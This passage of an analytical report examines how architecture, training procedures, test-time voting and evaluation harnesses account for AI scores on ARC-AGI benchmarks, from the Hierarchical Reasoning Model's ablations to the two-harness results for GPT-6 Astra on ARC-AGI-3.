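| JAT (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenVLA (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| π0 (2024) | Yes | Partly |
| NitroGen (2026) | Yes | Yes |

With π0, for example, anyone can repeat the language test, but nobody outside the company can rerun the original training to see when the language ability disappears. *Octo* (2024) describes an open-source robot model that, like Gato, puts instructions and images into one token sequence, so outsiders can also modify this kind of design.

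NitroGen is the closest to an open Gato for games. Its developers extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games, and trained one network to imitate them. *NitroGen* (2026) reports success rates on unseen games up to 52% higher than models trained from scratch. Like DARPA's transfer ratios, this relative gain could reflect a small improvement over a low baseline. The developers released the dataset, evaluation suite and weights, so another team could train a different architecture on the same videos and test it on the same games, which nobody outside DeepMind could do with Gato.

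## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: did the architecture earn the score?

Outsiders could examine the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) far more closely than Gato because Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published its code in 2025. Other researchers could replace one part at a time and see how far the model's score fell on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. Its high score turned out to depend much more on how it was trained than on its two modules, one slow and one fast. Sapient had credited the score to this brain-inspired architecture.

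### Learning a rule from a few examples

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a card game. If one needed three hands of practice and the other needed three million, the first is more intelligent in this sense.

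Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to test this. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed outline with the colour of the dot inside it. The system then gets one or two new grids and must produce the whole output grid for each. It has two attempts, and one wrong cell makes an answer wrong. Since the rules vary between tasks, memorising old ones should not help much.

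ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but often combines several rules or makes a rule depend on its context. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, describes a study in which 2 to 10 people attempted each task. People with no prior training could solve all the tasks.

### How HRM works

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from the observation that some brain regions work more slowly than others and guide the faster ones. HRM has 27 million parameters, divided mainly between two small transformers of identical design. The slow module is supposed to plan and the fast one to work out the details. Each keeps an internal state, which is a large array of numbers. On a puzzle, HRM works like this:

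1. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates its own state once, using the fast module's result.
3. Both steps happen a second time, and an output layer converts the slow module's state into a predicted grid.
4. An outer loop feeds both states back in and starts again from step 1, for up to 16 passes.

During training, the program compares the predicted grid with the right answer after every pass and adjusts the weights, a method Wang and colleagues call deep supervision. A learned halting signal lets training move on early from puzzles HRM has already solved, but in tests the model runs all 16 passes.

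For ARC-AGI, the researchers also created up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting, shifting or recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM answers every variant, the software undoes the changes in each answer, and the two most common answers become the two attempts.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM, trained from scratch on about 1,000 tasks, scored 40.3% on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had scored 34.5% and Claude 3.7 had scored 21.2%, although both are much larger than HRM.

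### The check on hidden tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on tasks that the model's developers had never seen. HRM solved 32% of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

ARC Prize gives HRM's public ARC-AGI-1 score as 41% rather than 40.3%, so the drop to 32% on the hidden set is nine points. This is not strong evidence of overfitting, because nobody had matched the difficulty of the two sets and 100 tasks is a small sample. ARC Prize would have expected a badly overfitted model to fall to about 10% or lower. It called 32% impressive for such a small model, but did not consider HRM's 2% on ARC-AGI-2 (two or three puzzles) meaningful progress.

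ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one plain transformer of equal size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
| Allow one refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations | 31% instead of 41% |
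| Use 300 variants per puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
| Use 30 variants per puzzle | Within 4% of the best score |

The first experiment tests the claim about hierarchy most directly. With a transformer in place of HRM's two modules and the rest of the system unchanged, including the outer loop, performance was nearly as good. Running either module more or fewer times per pass made HRM perform worse.

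The refinement loop mattered far more than the hierarchical architecture, mostly during training. ARC Prize trained one model with up to 16 passes and tested it with one. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with a single pass. Training the model to refine its earlier outputs apparently gave it better weights, even for answering in a single pass.

### Dividing the credit

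*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives more exact figures from these experiments: HRM scored 39.0% with the loop and 19% without it, while the transformer scored 35.7% with the loop. ARC Prize describes the two models as on par when each makes a single pass, so the transformer without the loop must also score close to 19%.

| | One pass | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | about 19% | 35.7% |
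| HRM's two modules | 19% | 39.0% |

From the top left to the bottom right, the score rises by 20 points. The modules' share of this gain depends on which part we add first. If we add the modules first, they contribute nothing and the loop contributes all 20 points. If we add the loop first, it contributes 16.7 points and the modules contribute 3.3. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over both orders, which gives the modules about 1.7 points and the loop about 18.3.

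The transformer had as many parameters as HRM but used less computing power. ARC Prize also did not tune the transformer's settings, whereas HRM's developers had chosen the pipeline for their own model. Both differences favour HRM, so the modules may contribute even less than the table suggests. Neither difference could easily explain the loop's large effect, because that effect appears within HRM itself.

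### Why HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle

Unlike a person, who looks at the demonstrations and the new grid together, HRM receives only a single input grid and an identifier, which is a code for the task and its variant. For each identifier, HRM stores an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. It has to learn from the demonstration pairs which transformation goes with each identifier, and then apply that transformation to the test grid.

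An identifier carries no information about a puzzle's rule until HRM has been trained on it. Before HRM can attempt a new puzzle, someone has to include that puzzle's demonstrations in its training data. ARC Prize's run on the 100 hidden tasks therefore combined training and testing, which is why it took over nine hours and cost $148.50. The tasks were new to HRM's developers, but the model had been trained on the tasks' demonstrations before it answered.

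Training on these demonstrations does not leak answers, because they are part of the question and everyone who takes the test may study them. The correct output for the test grid must stay hidden, and HRM did not train on that for any evaluation task. Training on a task's demonstrations just before answering it is an accepted method, known as test-time training. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu take this method to the extreme by starting from an untrained network for every puzzle, and they still solve about 20% of the public tasks.

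However, the identifier changes what the score means. HRM needs few examples, which counts in its favour on Chollet's definition, but it takes hours of training on a whole batch of puzzles to turn them into a skill. The variants also supply knowledge that people already had, such as which changes to a grid preserve its structure.

HRM still reached 31% without the other 560 tasks in its training data, so ARC Prize concluded that most of the score came from memorising solutions to the specific evaluation tasks. But those 560 tasks accounted for about a quarter of the original score, and training on some of the 400 evaluation tasks could also have improved results on others. ARC Prize suspected that training on each task separately would lower HRM's score to Liao and Gu's level, but did not have time to check.

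### The case for HRM's authors

Wang and colleagues ran their own control by training an ordinary transformer in HRM's setup. It scored 21.0%, about half of HRM's result. However, HRM also had the halting loop, so the comparison changed both the architecture and the loop. ARC Prize tested a transformer with the loop, and most of the gap disappeared.

A better defence of HRM rests on what counts as its architecture. If the term includes how a system learns, as it usually does, then the loop and deep supervision belong to the architecture as much as the two modules do. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" describes the loop and deep supervision and explains the reasons for them. On this reading, the architecture does account for much of the score, although the hierarchy that gave the model its name does not.

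ARC-AGI may also be a poor test of the benefits of hierarchy. Wang and colleagues found that extra passes at test time helped HRM on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI, where most solutions need only a few transformations. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles, HRM solved 55% after training on 1,000 examples. It also found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes, while the ordinary transformer they compared it with solved none of the puzzles or mazes.

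The HRM team told ARC Prize that they used identifiers because an earlier version, which received the demonstrations as part of its input, worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles but did worse on the small official set. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison.

The two modules develop different roles during training. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in while HRM solved Sudoku puzzles. The figure was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, compared with about 41 for both in an untrained copy. The trained modules' ratio is similar to the ratio that neuroscientists have found between regions of the mouse brain. This evidence is correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and two modules can specialise without solving more puzzles than one module would.

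### A smaller model with one network

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the repeated refinement but discards the hierarchy. It is a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It maintains two states, which are simple to interpret: one holds the current answer and the other is a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer once.

TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. To find out why TRM did better, Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's features back one at a time and tested each version on Sudoku-Extreme.

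| HRM feature restored | Puzzles solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (full TRM) | 87.4% | |
| Extra pass to train the halting signal | 86.1% | 1.3 |
| Two separate networks | 82.4% | 5.0 |
| No averaging of weights during training | 79.9% | 7.5 |
| Four layers, with fewer updates | 79.5% | 7.9 |
| Self-attention | 74.7% | 12.7 |
| Fewer updates per pass | 73.7% | 13.7 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% | 30.9 |
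| HRM itself | 55.0% | 32.4 |

The one-step gradient is a shortcut for deciding how to change the weights. HRM traces an error back only through the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed. This saves memory and is a good approximation if the states have nearly stopped changing. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM makes only a few updates before using the shortcut, so its states are unlikely to have settled. TRM instead traces the error through a full cycle of updates.

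The seven losses add up to 79 points, but HRM is only 32.4 points behind TRM. The features' effects evidently overlap, so the losses in the last column don't measure how much each feature contributes to the gap. The 5-point loss for separate networks, for example, measures only their effect in a system that has all of TRM's other features.

Ablation results may also not carry over to another benchmark. Self-attention, which lets a transformer relate each cell of a grid to the others, lowered TRM's score on Sudoku by 12.7 points. But on ARC-AGI-1, TRM scored 44.6% with self-attention and 29.6% without it. The table therefore cannot explain TRM's lead over HRM on ARC-AGI.

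TRM solved more of the Sudoku puzzles with two states than with one (71.9%) or seven (77.6%). Using two states in HRM may therefore have been the right choice, even if hierarchy was the wrong explanation for why it works.

### What produced TRM's score

TRM won the top paper award in the 2025 contest, and ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winning entry, which scored 24% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, used components based on it. The contest's time limit made TRM hard to use as published. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) estimates that an entry had time for about 15,000 training steps, compared with 750,000 for the original, and each step had to be half as large, which left one hundredth of the original training. The paper proposes training on public puzzles in advance and using the contest time only to fine-tune on the new ones.

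In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a trained copy of TRM published by ARC Prize on the 400 public evaluation tasks. They counted only its first answer to each task, so their scores are not comparable with the 44.6% score, which allows two attempts.

| Test | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1,000 variants with voting | 40.00% |
| One run on the original puzzle | 29.25% |
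| Voting, with a blank identifier | 0% |
| Voting, with a random identifier | 0% |

Voting added 10.75 points without any change to the network. ARC Prize had found that the number of votes made little difference to HRM, but those experiments mainly compared larger and smaller pools of votes. Most of the benefit may come from the first few dozen votes.

Roye-Azar and colleagues compare TRM to a lookup table, in which the identifier retrieves a rule and the network applies it. The zero scores fit this, since a wrong identifier would retrieve the wrong rule. But those scores show only that TRM needs the identifier, and the rule could be stored in the embedding, the shared weights or both. Roye-Azar and colleagues also say that the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with those used in training. This is hard to reconcile with their result, because an identifier absent from training should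 have worked no better than a random one.

Recursion added little to TRM's score at test time. With voting, TRM reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after the fourth. This matches ARC Prize's finding that HRM's loop mainly improves what the network learns during training.

### Looking inside HRM

ARC Prize tested only ARC-AGI, so Wang and colleagues could still have been right that hierarchy helps on Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in a critique with the same main title, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The fast module alone did about as well on Sudoku-Extreme as the two modules together. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a transformer with a refinement loop and no hierarchy solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than HRM, while a transformer without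 a loop did much worse. Their baselines had broadly matched sizes and training settings. The evidence against the hierarchy is therefore about as good on Sudoku as on ARC-AGI.

Rodrigues and Kang also changed each module's state while HRM was running. In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow module's state, and freezing the fast module's state made almost no difference. In mazes, the route was in the fast module's state. Replacing that state with one from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step onward. The names "planner" and "worker" therefore don't describe fixed roles.

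Studies disagree about how the loop helps. Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's answers improve gradually with each pass. Ren and Liu (*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, 2026) found that on individual puzzles, the error usually stays high for many passes and then drops to zero almost instantly. They describe HRM as guessing until it reaches a state that stops changing, which can be a wrong answer. Both patterns can be true, since sudden solutions at different passes produce a smooth average.

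HRM also failed some puzzles with a single empty cell. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, and adding easier versions to the training data fixed these failures and raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then raised the score to 96.9%, still without changing its two modules, by letting it attempt altered versions of each puzzle and combining the answers of several saved copies of the network.

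Ge and colleagues achieved more than 90% in a simpler way, by letting HRM stop when its halting signal indicated that it had finished. They think the extra passes had been spoiling correct answers. Ren and Liu saw this on easy puzzles, but on Sudoku-Extreme they found that HRM kept a correct solution once it reached one. If so, stopping early should not have helped much, and the large gain needs another explanation. ARC Prize also found that the number of passes at test time made little difference, though on different puzzles.

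HRM scored well on hard puzzles but was not robust. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested an HRM trained on standard 9×9 Sudoku. It solved 63.5% of the 9×9 puzzles but none of the 4×4 ones, which have the same rules and are much easier for people.

Good controls can take too long to run. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which introduces a later model in this family, compares it with a looped transformer on Sudoku but not on ARC-AGI. Training the looped transformer on ARC-AGI would have taken about 97 days on eight graphics processors, compared with five days for the new model. Omitting the comparison was reasonable for a small laboratory, but readers cannot tell how much of the new model's ARC-AGI score a simpler loop would have matched.

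### Similar scores without recursion

An ordinary eight-layer transformer later did as well as TRM. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training the model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model has no recursion, but like HRM and TRM it has a separate embedding for each task. Removing these embeddings cut the score from 44% to 24%, as did replacing the three-dimensional encoding of each cell's position with a one-dimensional one.

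When the developer trained the transformer on one task at a time, its score fell to 20%, close to Liao and Gu's result. More than half of the transformer's score therefore depended on training on many tasks together. If HRM is similar, ARC Prize understated how much training on some puzzles improves HRM's score on others.

The developer also objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model. With 960 tasks, up to 1,000 variants of each and 512 numbers per embedding, the embedding table could hold about 490 million numbers, 70 times as many as the network. The 7 million figure therefore understates how much the system can store, although it fairly describes the computation per puzzle, which uses only one row of the table. The same applies to HRM's 27 million.

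N8Programs, in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, published results for another plain transformer, with 50 million parameters. The same starting network gives very different scores depending on what happens at test time:

| Procedure | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One answer, no further training | 9.0% |
| Test-time training and 128 votes | 47.75% |
| The same, pooling three separately trained copies | 51.5% |

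Scores within one architecture varied by more than 42 points, far more than the 3 to 5 points that separated HRM's modules from a transformer. Comparing two designs on this benchmark means little unless both get the same training on the demonstrations and the same number of votes.

By the end of 2026, much stronger systems had overtaken these small networks. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with the best scoring 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses a 176-billion-parameter language model, compressed to run on the contest's hardware, and several agents that write and test programs for each puzzle. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component.

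Small systems still appeared in the contest. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. TRM had solved 7.8% of the same set. Combined with the 2025 winner, the system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24% for the winner alone. It writes an explicit program for each puzzle, so anyone can read the rule it found. Researchers needed months of experiments to even approximate this for HRM.

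## One model, two scores: ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

HRM's developers and critics disagreed about which part of a small network was responsible for its score. With ARC-AGI-3, the dispute was about the software outside the network, called the harness. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights.

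### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Earlier ARC puzzles present all their examples at once, whereas ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one level in which the player must rotate a symbol and carry it to a goal without running out of energy, using refuelling stations that work only once.

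The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the design. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. A player has up to five keys, an undo command and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine rules the player met earlier.

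The 25 public games demonstrate the format. Another 55, called semi-private, are for testing commercial models. Those games pass through the model makers' servers, so there is a small risk that they leak. The remaining 55 are fully private and kept for the annual contest.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games in which at least two of them completed every level. Its report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

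### Training on lookalike puzzles

The foundation changed the format partly because it believed large models had become too familiar with the old one. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After a model has trained on millions of such puzzles, even a hidden task will probably resemble something in its training data.

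The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of numbers, without the benchmark's name or a colour key. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that ARC material was in the training data. But the public puzzles had been online for years, so the test doesn't show that anyone had trained the model on generated lookalikes, or how much familiarity with ARC raised its score.

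For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different rules. Designers had to avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

These choices make scores on the public games a poor guide to scores on the hidden ones. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

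### Scoring by the number of actions

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), rewards systems that need few actions:

Level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

Game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of level numbers

An unfinished level scores zero, and the benchmark score is the average over all games. The foundation sets the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason, run code or simulate future moves without adding to its count.

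Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on the first two and takes twice as many actions on the next two.

| Level | Weight | Human actions / agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **4.75** |

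The agent scores 4.75/15, or 31.7%. Without the squaring it would score 43.3%.

*ARC-AGI-3* also limits the credit for beating people, but its text and equation give different limits. The text caps each level's score at 115%. The equation caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 132%. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, applies the cap after squaring, in line with the text. The example above gets the same score either way, but an agent that easily beat people on the first four levels and took twice as many actions as they did on the fifth would score 85% under the text's limit and 96.5% under the equation's.

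A score of 100% is far above the average person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, and squaring sharply lowers the scores of players who use more moves. Testers also had little reason to save moves, because they earned $5 for each game they solved no matter how many they used.

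To control costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. However, a stopped model never reaches the later levels, which carry more weight. Suppose a model needed six times the human number of actions on the first of five levels and matched people on the rest. It would score 93.5% without the limit and zero with it.

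### The first rule against harnesses

At launch, the official leaderboard allowed no special harness. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and its whole reply carried over to the next turn, so it could keep notes. Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the semi-private games.

The foundation worried that a harness could contain its designer's knowledge of the games, in which case a high score would partly measure the designer's intelligence. It wanted to test models the way it tests people, who come to the test centre without preparation.

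The foundation also had some experimental evidence. Researchers had built general harnesses using three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model search its history of moves by writing Python code. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without it.

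The Duke harness helped a great deal with TR87 and not at all with BP35, neither of which was among the three games the researchers had worked with. This is evidence that success on familiar games carries over unevenly to unfamiliar ones, whereas the foundation concluded that it does not carry over. The TR87 result does support another of the foundation's conclusions, that the format of the screen data was not what held the model back.

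Banwait disagrees about the format. In one trial on the first level of a public game, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the screen as numbers, but succeeded in 12 to 24 when it received a picture of the same screen. One trial on one level is weak evidence, and it does not explain how the Duke harness succeeded on TR87 with the original format.

The rule did not isolate the network either, because the foundation accepted that a model might use tools of its own on its maker's servers, where outsiders cannot see them. The foundation expected the best harness ideas to end up there. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. An outside researcher who added a memory system would therefore break the rule, but the company that sold the model could run the same system on its own servers without breaking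 it.

The official setup also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announces a score of 1.5%, links to a new version of the prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. Scores from before and after that revision are not strictly comparable.

### Letting a model keep its reasoning

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, so OpenAI was puzzled and examined some of its attempts at the games. Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

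OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the settings' combined effect, so the figures don't show which mattered more.

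Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, so the worry about the designer's intelligence hardly applies. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

### Schema: writing the rules down as a program

Other harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. With Schema, the model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current one and the chosen action. The model and the harness then use this program in four ways:

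1. The model revises the program whenever it learns something about the game.
2. The harness replays every past move and lists those that the program gets wrong.
3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches a target the model has chosen.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the ordinary coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, which already let a model keep notes and run code. These are the scores on the public games:

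| Model | Coding harness | Schema | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 40.7 |

With the official basic harness, the four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Changing the harness therefore affected scores more than changing the model. Sol at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Fable 5 in the coding harnesses and slightly lower in Schema.

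The researchers also tested which parts of Schema matter, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games in which people need the most actions.

| Version | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% | |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No search for plans | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% | 20.5 |

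Stopping after a failed prediction helped most. In the level with refuelling stations, the version without this feature assumed that a station would work twice. It made 42 more moves after the first sign that it was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Eberding and colleagues had recommended much the same mechanism after their cart-pole experiment, which had not tested it.

With Schema, Fable 5 used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 public levels. This is impressive, but the scoring suits Schema unusually well. A person has to try a route in the game or imagine it, while Schema can search many routes in its program without using any actions.

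An earlier announcement by the same team shows how selection can affect such results. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They ran every game with Opus 4.8, then used Fable 5 to rerun those that scored below 80%, and kept the better score. The 99.2% in the later paper is easier to interpret because it comes from Fable 5 alone.

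Banwait reports that Nvidia says its harness, AVO, scored 100% on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes AVO as taking Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% matches Opus 5's official score, and official scores come from hidden games. AVO's 100% comes from the easier public set, so the 70-point difference reflects both the harness and the change of games.

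### GPT-6 Astra and the two official harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter stores the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

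| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best score from each column and so compares different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 60 points, so the size of the harness effect depends on how much the model reasons before each move.

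With the Standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points. With the adapter, effort hardly mattered, and TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. This fits OpenAI's explanation from July. A model that loses its reasoning has to work out the game again at every turn, and extra effort partly makes up for the loss. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100% that real differences between effort levels might not show.

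News coverage, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from July. Sol's score came from the standard setup, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still an increase of about 55 percentage points in two months. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI and would publish both scores for each model from then on.

Contamination could have raised both of Astra's scores, since any developer could have generated lookalike games after March. It explains the gap between them less naturally, because the model had the same training in both cases. It could still contribute to the gap if the model had been trained on such games with its reasoning retained, which would prepare it better for the adapter than for the Standard harness.

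By December, newer models had narrowed the gap without closing it. Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, because it is so much higher than the Standard score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
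|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable scores highest with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter. The Standard scores differ by up to 31 points, but the adapter scores are within three points of one another, so they can no longer separate these models well.

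The foundation's results table gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each release. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6. A reader who didn't know about the two harnesses would attribute the whole difference to the models.

### The 2026 contest

The annual contest, by contrast, lets teams build any harness, but their whole system has to run without internet access on one graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Alexis Fox, who helped build the Duke harness, and co-authors won the first prize for a paper. Their method gives a model its complete history and lets it search that history with code.

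Two other entries, by Frieder and Banwait, come close to a comparison of harnesses because both used the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same type of processor with the same time limit. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries by their results on hidden games, while Banwait's scored 16.53%.

Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the context window fills up. Banwait's system concentrates on perception. Ordinary code turns each screen into a list of objects and their spatial relations, and marks which details are only guesses, such as which object the player controls.

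The 59-point difference cannot all be due to these designs. Frieder also compressed the model, trained a helper that speeds up its output and submitted one version of the model that had been trained further. Runs are limited to nine hours, so a faster system can finish more of the games.

In Banwait's results, the same system scored much higher on the public games than on the hidden ones, averaging 63.5% on the public set in a single pass. That average weights every level equally, unlike the official score, so the two figures are not directly comparable. However, the difference in weighting alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

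### Does memory belong to the architecture?

OpenAI argues that a test should resemble the way people use a model. Its models learn to solve problems with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex also preserve that reasoning. If it is removed after every move, the model can no longer see why it made the previous one. Designers of cognitive architectures such as Soar have always counted memory as a component, and it would be odd to exclude a language model's memory only because it sits outside the network.

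The foundation's argument is about comparing models. Each company's adapter stores something different, so a gap between two adapter scores could come from the networks or from what their adapters store. Testers can save the stored reasoning and send it back, but they cannot read it. Plain notes work with any model, but testers presumably cannot give one company's stored reasoning to another company's model.

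The Standard harness makes the model responsible for its own memory: it has to decide what will be useful later and write it down clearly enough to act on. This is a real skill, and Fable 5.2 may lead GPT-6.2 Astra because it is better at it. But a model whose training always preserved its reasoning has had little reason to learn this, so a low Standard score can reflect an unfamiliar way of working as well as weaker reasoning about the games.

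The more relevant score therefore depends on what a laboratory has proposed. If it has proposed a new network, the Standard harness is closer to a controlled test than the adapter is. If it has designed a network and memory to work together, the Standard harness disables part of the design, so the adapter score describes it better. The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much the memory contributes, although it combines the effect of keeping the reasoning with that of summarising old material.

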